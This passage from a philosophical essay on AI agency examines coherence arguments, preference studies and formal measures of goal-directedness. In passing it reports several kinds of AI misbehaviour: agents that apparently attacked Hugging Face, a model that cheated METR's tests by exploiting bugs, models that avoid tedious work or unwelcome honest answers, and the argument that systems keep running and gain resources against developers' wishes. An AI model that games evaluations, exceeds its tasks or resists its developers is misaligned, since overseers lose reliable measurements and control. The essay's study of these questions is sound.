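Even the chess program may be a less secure contrast case than it looks. One commenter on Shah's post imagined a program that learns which moves to explore and might exhaust the computer's memory. The operating system could then shut down other programs to free some, letting the chess program search more positions and win more often. Training would reinforce this behavior, although the chess program never represented the other programs. This is only a thought experiment, but it describes a system that gains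 resources without aiming at them.

### Arguing without the word "optimizer"

A defender of the argument for dangerous AI can respond by leaving out the examples and the disputed word:

1. The system predicts the results of its possible actions and picks those that lead to some outcome.
2. These actions can affect the world outside its task.
3. The outcome differs from what its developers want.
4. For most outcomes, continuing to run and gaining resources make success more likely.

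It follows that the system will tend to keep running and gain resources, even when its developers object. Someone who accepts all four premises can't avoid the conclusion by denying that the system is an optimizer or an agent. The reply therefore answers the complaint that everything depends on the choice of example. But each premise now needs its own evidence, and a comparison with human beings can no longer support several of them at once.

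The first premise is the hardest to establish. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A system might also predict and choose in this way on some tasks and follow habits on others. One could weaken the premise to require only that the system reliably brings about the outcome despite obstacles. Flint's tree would then satisfy it, but the fourth premise would no longer lead to the conclusion, since a tree doesn't choose actions because they help it grow.

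In a 2026 discussion of Shah's post, a defender of coherence arguments pointed out that developers often train AI systems by grading their results, so training penalizes systems that go round in circles, as the person trading fruit does. Preferences for having taken a particular path, on this view, would not survive such training. The defender cited an attack on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI later found its own agents had probably carried out. Another participant agreed that such training is a good reason to expect future systems to care about outcomes, but objected that this is a premise about how people train AI systems and does not follow from any coherence theorem.

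Shah's critics and defenders can therefore agree that the theorems alone don't imply danger and still disagree about how far training leads to goal-directedness. The attack is evidence that trained systems can work toward an outcome despite serious obstacles. It is weaker evidence that they would pursue the same outcome in a different situation, as the humans in the original comparison often do.

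## Features of agency that come apart in language models and the systems built on them

A scrub jay that hides food and later comes back for it plans, has preferences, uses its skills, acts without being told to and remembers where the food is. It is also a single bird, so it is clear what did the hiding. Animals have these features to different extents, and it is hard to say what the individual is in an ant colony, but the features usually occur together. Someone who learns the word "agent" from people, dogs and birds therefore rarely has to decide which of the features matters.

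Language models, which take in text and generate text in reply, have some features of agency without others. Developers build scaffolds around them, which add tools, a place to store notes and a loop that keeps calling the model until it finishes a task. A scaffold can give a model a feature it lacks by itself, or something like it.

### Planning

A chatbot asked to plan a wedding gives sensible steps in a sensible order, but few people think it wants the couple to marry. Unlike a jay, whose plans serve its own wants, a model can plan for any aim a user supplies.

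Models became better at planning partly because developers got them to write out intermediate steps before answering. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes this method and a more elaborate one in which a model writes several possible plans, evaluates each and continues with the best. Developers now train many models to do this without special instructions. The paper also cites studies, mostly from 2023, that found models poor at complex plans. That evidence is out of date, since models in scaffolds can now sometimes complete software tasks that take people a full working day. Planning is probably the feature of agency that models most clearly have.

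### Preferences

The person who paid to trade fruit in a circle had circular, and therefore incoherent, preferences. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between each pair of options would, on average, have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes. They found that circular preferences became rarer as models got larger, and occurred in less than 1 per cent of sets of three in the largest models. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number, also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

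Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. Shah's twitching robot, which maximizes a utility function made to fit its behavior, is an extreme case. They tested whether models' preferences carried over to new choices by writing three weaker and three stronger versions of 100 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used. Models then chose between each original or variant and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers one outcome to another should also prefer a better version of the first, so a coherent model should never choose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

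Across 16 models and settings, the choices kept this order in only 59.5 per cent of cases on average. The models could recognise the order, since they picked the stronger of two versions of the same outcome 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly.

The table gives the results for the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Order kept without reasoning | Order kept with reasoning |
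|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was not the most coherent, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with size. Reasoning helped at every size, though not in every model, since GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent when it reasoned.

The test is strict in that a single reversal among the six steps from the weakest to the strongest version counts as a failure. If each step had the same independent chance of reversing, a score of 59.5 per cent would mean that about one step in twelve did. But a model that chose all seven versions equally often would also pass, since its choices would never reverse. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, and its average choices barely changed from the weakest version to the strongest. A model can therefore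 score well partly because its choices respond little to the differences between versions.

These models only stated preferences, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. For example, a model could sort 5 words or 10, or write 4 metaphors or 8. Models, especially the more capable ones, were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The effect was about as strong as choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one in one of seven cases.

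Wang and colleagues found that circular preferences were rarer in more capable models when the models chose between questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). The result was similar for tasks from people's jobs, but the correlation largely disappeared (−0.25, based on 13 models) when they left out models that strongly favoured an option because of its position. They prefer to keep those models in, because circular preferences are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for measuring how coherent a model's choices are, but a model that picks whichever task comes first has shown no preference between the tasks.

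Irrelevant details other than position can also affect a model's choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests of 30 models that chose between short-term and long-term options. Relabelling the options usually made little difference, but describing the situation differently changed some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and others' hardly at all. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model ranks countries differently depending on the context in which people use it. Its ranking of 50 varied outcomes stayed mostly the same across contexts, but the rates at which it would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. Similarly, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that six models' direct estimates of what flights, apartments and hotels were worth to a customer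 disagreed with their choices between priced offers.

People's choices also depend on how they are asked, so requiring perfect consistency would exclude people too. The evidence suggests that models have real tendencies to choose some things over others, but that these tendencies depend on the surrounding text more than a jay's food preferences depend on which tree it is in.

### Playing characters

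One explanation for this dependence is that a model plays characters who have preferences but has none of its own. Ajayi and colleagues trace this view to work by Murray Shanahan and others in 2023. On this view, a model trained on huge amounts of human writing learns to imitate many kinds of people, and takes on one of them in response to the text it receives. If someone asks a model to speak as a miser and then as a philanthropist, it will express opposite preferences about money, and neither set is more the model's own than the other.

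A human actor who plays Macbeth pretends to want the crown while really wanting applause or a salary. On the role-play view of language models, there may be nobody behind the character who wants anything. The model would still plan, since something has to produce the character's plans, but the goals would belong to the character rather than to the model.

This doesn't mean the preferences are superficial. Ajayi and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that characters correspond to stable patterns inside a model that affect many kinds of behaviour. If developers train a model to play one character nearly all the time, that character's preferences could predict the model's behaviour as well as a person's preferences predict hers. Wang and colleagues found that models from ten developers had similar preferences about which questions to answer, possibly because all ten train their models to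 play a similar helpful assistant. But a helpful assistant should be willing to do tedious work, and the models avoided it. Either the character is not exactly the one developers intended, or some preferences come from elsewhere.

### Ability and the use of ability

An animal that is able to get food and wants it will usually try. If a model fails at a task, however, it may have lacked the ability or it may not have used the ability it had. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured these separately. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

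$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where R_actual is how well the model does on average, R_random is how well it would do by acting at random, and R_able is how well it would do if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means that it used everything it had, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Towers average 15 centimetres with random choices and 17.5 with perfect ones. If a model is skilled enough to average 17 but only averages 16.5, it achieves 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could gain over random choice, so its score is 0.75. If a second model is only skilled enough to average 16, and does average 16, its score is 1. The second model is more goal-directed by this measure, although it builds shorter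 towers.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, without scaffolds, on four tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

- Information gathering: the model builds the tallest two-block tower. Each measurement of a block has a typical error of 10 per cent of its height, so the model should measure blocks repeatedly.
- Cognitive effort: the model learns the heights and works out how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
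- Plan and execute: the model also builds the towers. One move in five goes wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- Combined: the model has to measure the blocks, divide them and build the towers.

They estimated each model's ability by testing the steps separately, for example by asking the model only to find the height of one block. They then simulated how it would perform on the larger task if it did each step as well as it had done that step alone.

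On the information gathering and combined tasks, no model seemed to use its abilities fully, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the gap could be due to chance. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and took none. On the plan and execute task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high despite making mistakes, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. OpenAI's GPT-4 models built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but were no better than the other models at the whole task, so their scores were lower.

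The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on a test where a tower fell down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Rebuilding it is close to what Nagel meant by persistence. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But encouragement didn't bring it up to the level its abilities allowed. How fully a model uses its abilities therefore looks like a fairly stable feature of the model, though all of this evidence comes from stacking blocks.

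A low score can have other explanations. A model might do each step well but lack the planning ability to combine them, though Everitt and colleagues read the models' output and found that this was rarely the problem. Developers may also have trained models to give short answers or finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring may be pursuing another goal. The score only measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A person who does a sloppy job because she wants to get home would also score badly without being any less of an agent.

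### Starting, remembering and being one thing

A model does nothing until it receives text. In the nearest thing to an experiment on unprompted action, Wang and colleagues told 20 models that they had free time and gave them a web search tool and the ability to run programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, and some weaker models got confused by the tools and stopped early. More capable models used the tools more. Models can evidently choose an activity when nobody specifies one, but somebody still had to start the session and tell them that they were free, whereas a jay starts and chooses its own activities.

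A model also keeps no record of its conversations. Its weights hold what it learned in training, and they don't change as people use it. A chatbot seems to remember what a user said because the software sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new message. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing.

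Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, consider the reply that the weights are a kind of memory, and answer that they are not a stable enough basis for the memory we expect of agents. For some purposes the weights also hold the wrong kind of information, which is more like what someone learned at school than her memory of what she promised this morning.

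With a language model, unlike a jay, it is also unclear what the individual is. If a thousand people talk to the same model at once, there is one set of weights and a thousand conversations, none of which affects the others. There may be more than a thousand characters, if some users ask for several. Whether we count one agent, a thousand or more depends on whether we identify the agent with the weights, the conversation or the character.

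Perrier and Bennett argue that this has to be settled before we can ask whether something plans or pursues goals. They list four conditions that anything must meet to be an agent, though meeting them is not enough:

- Identifiability: we can tell it apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
- Continuity: it remains the same thing during a session.
- Persistence: it remains the same thing from one session to the next.
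- Consistency: its descriptions and actions do not contradict one another.

They think a model by itself has trouble with all four, because it keeps no record, its answers are partly random, small changes in wording can greatly alter them, and it interacts with the world only through text.

### What a scaffold adds

The loop in a scaffold sends the model the result of each step and prompts it for the next, so nobody has to write a message every time. A person or a timer still has to start the loop, but it can then run for hours. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this moves the source of activity partly toward the model, because the model's output becomes part of its next input. They compare a model by itself to something rolling downhill, and allow that a model in a scaffold can reshape the slope.

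A loop can also supply persistence. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a robot cook that gets 98 per cent of a recipe right and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a task has 50 steps, each with a 98 per cent chance of success, and one mistake ruins everything, the chance of finishing is about 36 per cent. The chance is much higher if the model can check its work and repair most of its mistakes. But checking depends on the same model, and Barandiaran and Almendros cite research suggesting that models were not much better at judging plans than at making them.

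Stored notes let a system continue yesterday's work. Perrier and Bennett object that the notes are only more text for the model to read, that it may misinterpret or contradict them, and that the model itself never changes. One could reply that a person who relies on a diary still remembers her appointments in the sense needed to keep them. A relevant difference from a jay's memory is that anyone with access can edit the notes, copy them or give them to a different model.

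Tools let the system change things without a person carrying out its suggestions. They also leave a log of what the system did, which Perrier and Bennett acknowledge makes its actions easier to trace. Tools add nothing to the system's preferences. The goal usually comes from a written instruction, and the same scaffold can fix a program or book a hotel depending on that instruction.

Scaffolds may even make it harder to say what the individual is. Suppose a company's assistant, Ada, consists of a model, a file of notes and some tools. The company replaces the model with a newer one but keeps the notes, the tools and the name. It moves the old model to another assistant, which starts with an empty file. If Ada is the model, it has moved and lost its memory. If Ada is the notes, it has stayed where it was but may now have different preferences and abilities. Ada could also be whatever the company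 calls Ada. Perrier and Bennett point out that companies keep their own identity through stable legal practices, so something similar might work for AI systems. But people would then set the boundary, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) required an agent to set its own.

A scaffold adds efficacy, a form of memory, and the ability to continue without help, so the same model can have very different agentic profiles depending on its scaffold. A scaffold doesn't add a goal of the system's own or a clear boundary.

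### Completing a task and pursuing the goal as set

People normally take success as evidence that an agent was pursuing the goal it achieved. A June 2026 result from METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, shows how this can mislead. METR was trying to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in a scaffold. This is how long people would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

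GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving one's score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depends on how one scores these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
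| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. One reason is that only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR also notes that the instructions in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating may not be a feature of the model alone. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

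The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model behaved the same way in each case. The estimates differ only in whether the goal was to pass the test or to solve the task within the rules. The model may have been pursuing a high score, trying to do the task without caring about the rules, or repeating whatever had worked in training without aiming at either. As with Scheffler's cat at the mousehole, the behaviour fits several goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that success becomes weaker evidence about a system's goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may find it useful to appear helpful.

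The result also complicates Everitt and colleagues' measure. If a test records only the final score, a model that cheats successfully looks highly goal-directed. It may well be using its abilities fully, but not toward the goal its user intended. In the summer of 2026, AI agents also went beyond their assigned tasks outside the laboratory, most notably in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether these systems are agents

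Barandiaran and Almendros concede that it is hard to deny agency to ChatGPT if the mind is a system that processes representations. Someone who reads that it will rain and knows what umbrellas do will conclude that they should take one, and a language model can make the same inference. It can't carry the umbrella, but it can tell someone else to. Barandiaran and Almendros also discuss Floridi's view that agency requires only the ability to act and independence from outside control, which lets him describe such systems as agents without intelligence.

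They reject this as too liberal because it doesn't distinguish an action, such as reaching for a bicycle, from something that merely happens, such as being blown toward it by the wind. Judging language models by the 2009 conditions, they conclude that a model doesn't produce or maintain itself, has no norms of its own, and only partly meets the condition of being the source of its activity. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a library that talks. Its text has the structure of purposeful human writing because it learned from such writing, but the model has nothing at stake in achieving the purpose.

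These conditions come from biology, but they don't exclude machines simply for lacking a metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a network of habits that keeps itself going can also make something an individual, as it does in a person who acts to remain the philosopher she is. A scaffolded system that earned money, paid for its own computers and changed its methods when it ran short would at least have something to lose, and it would be harder for them to rule out as an agent than ChatGPT.

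Perrier and Bennett reach a similar verdict, but their objection is that the systems are unstable, not that they aren't alive. This instability makes it unsafe to rely on them as one would on a person or a traditional program. Perrier and Bennett think scaffolds reduce the instability but cannot remove it without losing the flexibility that makes language models useful. They answer the objection that people are inconsistent too by arguing that a person remains the same person however someone describes her, while a change of wording can alter what a language model does and even what it seems to be. They want researchers to measure how far each system meets the conditions for being an agent. Their case depends partly on facts that could change, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros would not count a model as an agent just because it became more consistent.

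On another view, an agent needs goals, an ability to act, knowledge of its situation and an ability to plan, but different parts can supply these. A client can get her plans from a consultant, and when a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the patient's wishes supply the goal while the doctor plans and acts. In a scaffolded system, a written instruction could supply the goal, a language model the plans, a search engine the knowledge, and other software the actions. The whole system might be an agent even if none of its parts is.

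If that is possible, developers could build strong planners that have no goals of their own, which might be safer. But the human examples are weak evidence for this, because the consultant and the doctor are complete agents who set their own goals aside. Navigation software is better evidence, since it plans routes without having goals of its own, but it works in only one narrow domain. It is an open question whether developers can train a general planner without giving it something like goals. The tedium aversion that Wang and colleagues found is a small reason for doubt, since no one seems to have intended it.

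### Inference when the features separate

The table compares a jay and a company with a language model, both by itself and in a scaffold. The entries for the language model are rough because different models gave different results.

| Feature | Scrub jay | Model alone | Model in a scaffold | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Yes, for its own needs | Yes, for aims a user supplies | Yes, and revises plans as it goes | Yes, through its staff |
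| Has stable preferences | Yes | Partly: they vary with wording | Partly: others can rewrite its goal | Mostly |
| Uses its ability toward a given goal | Not applicable: nobody gives it goals | Often not fully, in 2025 | Often, but not always the goal as set | Varies |
| Acts unprompted | Yes | No | Yes, once something starts it | Yes |
| Remembers across time | Yes | No, only what it learned in training | Yes, in notes that others can change | Yes, in records |
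| Is one bounded individual | Yes | Unclear: many conversations at once | Unclear: one can swap its parts | Yes, in law |

A cluster theorist can classify all of these cases by deciding which combinations of features are sufficient for agency. But people also use concepts to infer what they haven't observed. Someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal plans can reasonably infer that it has needs, remembers things and is a single individual.

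If the six features always occurred together, we could infer all six from learning that something was an agent. Suppose instead that each feature occurred in half of all systems, independently of the others, and that having at least four was enough to be an agent. Then 22 of the 64 possible combinations would qualify, and an agent would have any particular feature with a probability of 16/22, or about 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for systems in general. The word "agent" would still be informative, but much less so. If the definition required only three particular features, we could be certain that an agent had those three but would learn nothing about the others.

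The features of agency are partly connected in actual AI systems. Tools are of little use to a system that can't plan, and developers tend to add tools, notes and loops together. In animals, the features are connected for different reasons. Planning is useful to a jay because the jay has needs, so it would be surprising to find an animal that planned and needed nothing. Developers give a model the ability to plan because its users have needs. Planning is therefore poor evidence that a model has needs, though it is good evidence that an animal does.

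This suggests checking, for each inference from one feature of agency to another, whether whatever connects the features in animals also connects them in the system. An animal's plans end when it dies, because its memory, its wants and its ability to act depend on one body. If someone shuts down a scaffolded model halfway through a task, the instruction and the notes may still be on a disk, and another copy can use them to continue the task.

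## Whether degrees of agency rule out a single formal definition

Many people would say that a language model in a scaffold is an agent to some degree. Some go on to argue that nobody can define "agent" exactly:

1. Agency comes in degrees.
2. A formal definition divides things sharply into those that meet it and those that don't.
3. So agency has no formal definition.

Even if agency comes in degrees, that doesn't rule out a single formal definition, because many formal definitions don't divide things sharply. Engineers define the gradient of a road as the height it gains divided by the horizontal distance it covers. This definition is exact, but it gives each road a number instead of sorting roads into steep and not steep. A formal definition of agency could work the same way.

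### A mouse, some cheese and a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this kind. It treats behaviour as goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that we can predict the behaviour by assuming the system is trying to bring that outcome about. The measure formalises an idea from Dennett's intentional stance.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Suppose we guess that it wants the cheese, and assign a utility of 1 to getting it and −1 to missing it. Even a mouse that wants cheese may be clumsy, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a cheese-seeking mouse could have. For each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves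 it, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill. For a single choice, the predicted probability of going toward the cheese is

$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where β is how strongly the goal controls the choice. If β is 0 the mouse tosses a coin, and as β grows it hardly ever misses. The best prediction for this mouse has a β of about 0.69, which makes p exactly 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse did, minus the same average for pure guessing:

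$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. In between, the score rises smoothly. It would be 0.02 for a mouse that succeeded 60 per cent of the time and 0.37 for one that succeeded 90 per cent of the time. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign.)

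They also tested the measure on programs in a simulated world of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. A program that made a tenth of its moves at random scored 2.4 for pursuing the goal the researchers had set. The score fell to 0.20 when half the moves were random and to 0.008 when nine tenths were. One left-or-right choice can add at most about 0.69 to the total, so ten can add up to about 6.9. A simple device that makes many choices can therefore outscore a clever one that makes few, and anyone comparing two systems has to decide which of their choices to count.

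Formal definitions of agency can be sharp too. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had earlier proposed that an agent is a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change, so a system either is an agent or isn't. MacDermott and colleagues object that the answer depends on which parts of a diagram the modeller labels as workings, so the same mouse can be an agent in one diagram and not in another. Both groups were trying to formalise Dennett's idea, but formalising it didn't settle whether the definition should be sharp or graded, so that was a choice each group made.

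The measure also deals with Shah's point that even a twitching robot maximizes some utility function. The robot would get a perfect score if we allowed goals that consist of its own movements, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring only goals about something other than the system's actions, such as where the cheese ends up.

The measure does less well with Nagel's marble. If we treat the direction in which the marble rolls as its choice and the bottom of the bowl as its goal, the marble scores as highly as the perfect mouse, because MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal only with random guessing, not with gravity. An earlier method they describe, by Laurent Orseau and two co-authors, estimates the probability that something is an agent and not "just a device". That comparison could favour gravity, but the probability measures how sure we should be that something is an agent,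 not how much of an agent it is.

### Persistence and plasticity in numbers

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put off the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and measured the two properties that Nagel had required. They define persistence as

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

where N is the number of moves something makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. If 60 of 100 moves go toward the goal and half would have done so by chance, persistence is 0.2. Beside a wall, where perhaps only a third of random moves would lead toward the goal, the same 60 moves give 0.4.

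Their measure of plasticity is 1/S, where S is how much longer the route becomes for each extra unit of starting distance. Something that always goes straight to its goal has a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimetre of distance adds two centimetres to the route, plasticity is 0.5.

They applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person who had to find a hidden heat source under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid, 40 times.

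| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the goal line was |
| Person | 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances | 0.18 |

A persistence of 0.04 means that 52 per cent of the bacteria's moves went the right way. The person was far more persistent, especially within about ten centimetres of the heat source, where he could feel the warmth. But his routes were much less direct.

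Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species, because the tasks were so different. The bacteria's plasticity was also measured only in those that reached the goal line, while the person's measurement includes long searches with nothing to guide him. Still, persistence and plasticity clearly don't always go together. Lee and McShea imagine one person who moves toward her goal in tiny zigzags, nearly always getting closer but taking a very long route, and another who mostly drifts about but occasionally rushes straight at the goal. The first is more persistent and the second more plastic, so we could rank them overall only by weighting the two properties, as with the Waymo car and Claude.

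Lee and McShea set no cut-off above which something is goal-directed, and they apply their measures to systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They need that agreement because a marble in a bowl of treacle would roll straight to the bottom and stop, scoring a perfect 1 for both properties. The measures also require the researcher to know where the goal is, so we can't use them to work out what Scheffler's cat is after at its empty mousehole.

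### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures go wrong in very simple cases:

- There is no cheese in the grid. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese.
- A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so again nothing separates random behaviour from the best behaviour.
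- A black hole replaces the cheese. Whichever way the mouse goes, it ends up in the hole.

MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect (Proposition 3.3), which covers the case of the missing cheese. If nothing the mouse does changes its chance of getting cheese, all behaviour is equally successful. The most random behaviour with that level of success is tossing a coin, so we predict a coin toss if we assume that the mouse wants cheese. That prediction is no better than guessing, so the score is ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0, however the mouse moves.

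Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score anything could get in that grid, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This is true only in the sense that all behaviour there scores 0. The score measures how much the supposed goal helps us predict behaviour, and here it doesn't help at all.

They doubt that the proposition also covers the black hole case, since the mouse's moves change its path. But the proof still works if the goal is only to end up in the hole, because both moves lead there. So all behaviour is again equally successful, and the score is 0. If the goal is to enter the hole from the left, the mouse's moves affect whether it succeeds, so a score above 0 is correct.

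The stone is a stronger objection than it first appears. If we say the stone has only one option, its score must be 0. But suppose a careless modeller gives it three options, namely left, right and staying put. The stone always stays put and never gets the cheese. If we assume it is avoiding cheese, we should expect it to stay or move away with a probability of one half each, while pure guessing gives each option one third. The stone then scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/3), or about 0.41, for avoiding cheese. A sensible modeller would leave out moves the stone can't make, but the formula doesn't specify which those are.

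Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that cases like these "could easily be addressed". Their argument relies more on the question of how to describe a goal.

### How finely to describe a goal

A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could distinguish a goal from the same goal with an added condition, such as winning a tennis match from winning it in under an hour.

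The measure can distinguish some of these. Suppose the cheese is cheddar half the time and brie the other half, and the mouse always runs to cheddar but moves at random when the cheese is brie. Its score is 0.35 for the goal of getting cheddar and only 0.13 for the goal of getting cheese. If the cheese were always cheddar, both goals would score 0.69. Descriptions that lead to different predictions get different scores, but only if the mouse meets situations where the predictions differ.

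A result from the simulated world with the cliff shows how this can mislead. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and took a program that was optimal for the larger goal. It scored 18.9 for pursuing that goal, but 35.4 when they searched for the goal that best predicted its moves. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal containing only those squares predicted its moves better. Judging by the score, we would conclude that the program was pursuing two or three particular squares, although by construction any of the four satisfied its goal.

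MacDermott and colleagues concede that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. They say we should think of it as the evidence a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and that a system may be goal-directed even when that evidence is lacking.

Goal-directedness can be measured objectively once we choose the options and possible goals to measure against, because everyone who measures correctly then gets the same answer. The mouse's score of 0.19 for getting cheese is objective in this sense, just as a train's speed is objective once we choose whether to measure it relative to the track or to a passing car. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively", because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right if they mean that the mouse has no score apart from any list of options and possible goals.

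The comparison with speed is limited because we can convert a speed relative to the track into a speed relative to the car, but no rule converts a score for one set of goals into a score for another. Someone still has to choose the goals, and the measure doesn't make any one choice correct.

They also point out that an exact measure can be impossible to compute in practice. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for monitoring real AI systems, which interact with people and with one another. But the difficulty of computing the measure doesn't show that the definition is wrong, just as the impossibility of running AIXI doesn't show that Hutter defined it badly.

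Looking inside a system may not avoid the problem of choosing a description. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained two kinds of simple classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They infer that networks don't store goals in any one recognisable form. They may be right, but the experiment covered only very simple networks and classifiers, and they admit that the classifiers may be to blame.

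### A weighted list is a definition too

Cluster theorists have their own difficulty with formal definitions, since some cluster accounts turn out to be definitions. Take the five weighted features from the earlier table of a human, an insect and a thermostat. With a threshold of 0.5, 19 of the 32 possible combinations of features qualify. The rule says that something is an agent if and only if at least one of the following holds:

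- It gets round obstacles, and it also senses and corrects, plans or acts unprompted.
- It maintains its own boundary, and it does at least two of these: sensing and correcting, planning, acting unprompted.
- It senses and corrects, plans and acts unprompted.

This is a cluster account because no single feature is necessary. Yet the rule gives an exact answer in every case, since scoring at least 0.5 is both necessary and sufficient for being an agent. A weighted cluster with a fixed threshold is therefore a formal definition of "agent".

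The five weights and the threshold settle all 32 combinations of features, including ones nobody has come across, and the rule can be wrong about them. If informed people agreed that something with only the last three features was not an agent, they would have refuted the rule as surely as Gettier refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Wittgenstein might have dismissed the rule as another trick with words. That would be fair if it merely listed everything people call an agent, because it would then tell us nothing about the next case.

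A cluster theorist can make the threshold vague, for example by treating scores between 0.4 and 0.6 as borderline. But this replaces one exact rule with another, as does Hampton's S-shaped curve, which assigns each score a definite result. To show that "agent" has no formal definition, she has to argue that no fixed set of weights is right.

The list of features may be open-ended. Before scaffolds existed, nobody writing about agents had to consider a memory that other people can edit, or a goal that anyone with access to a file can replace. Both now seem relevant. A participant in a 2026 LessWrong discussion gave a reason to expect more such additions, arguing that agents invent theories, so a theory of agents "keeps pulling more stuff into itself". A defender of definitions can answer that there must be some reason for including memory and leaving out colour. If she can state that reason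 exactly, perhaps as the rule that a feature belongs if it improves our predictions of the system's behaviour, then the reason is the definition and the list only applies it. The cluster theorist has to maintain that no such reason exists, or that it can't be stated in general.

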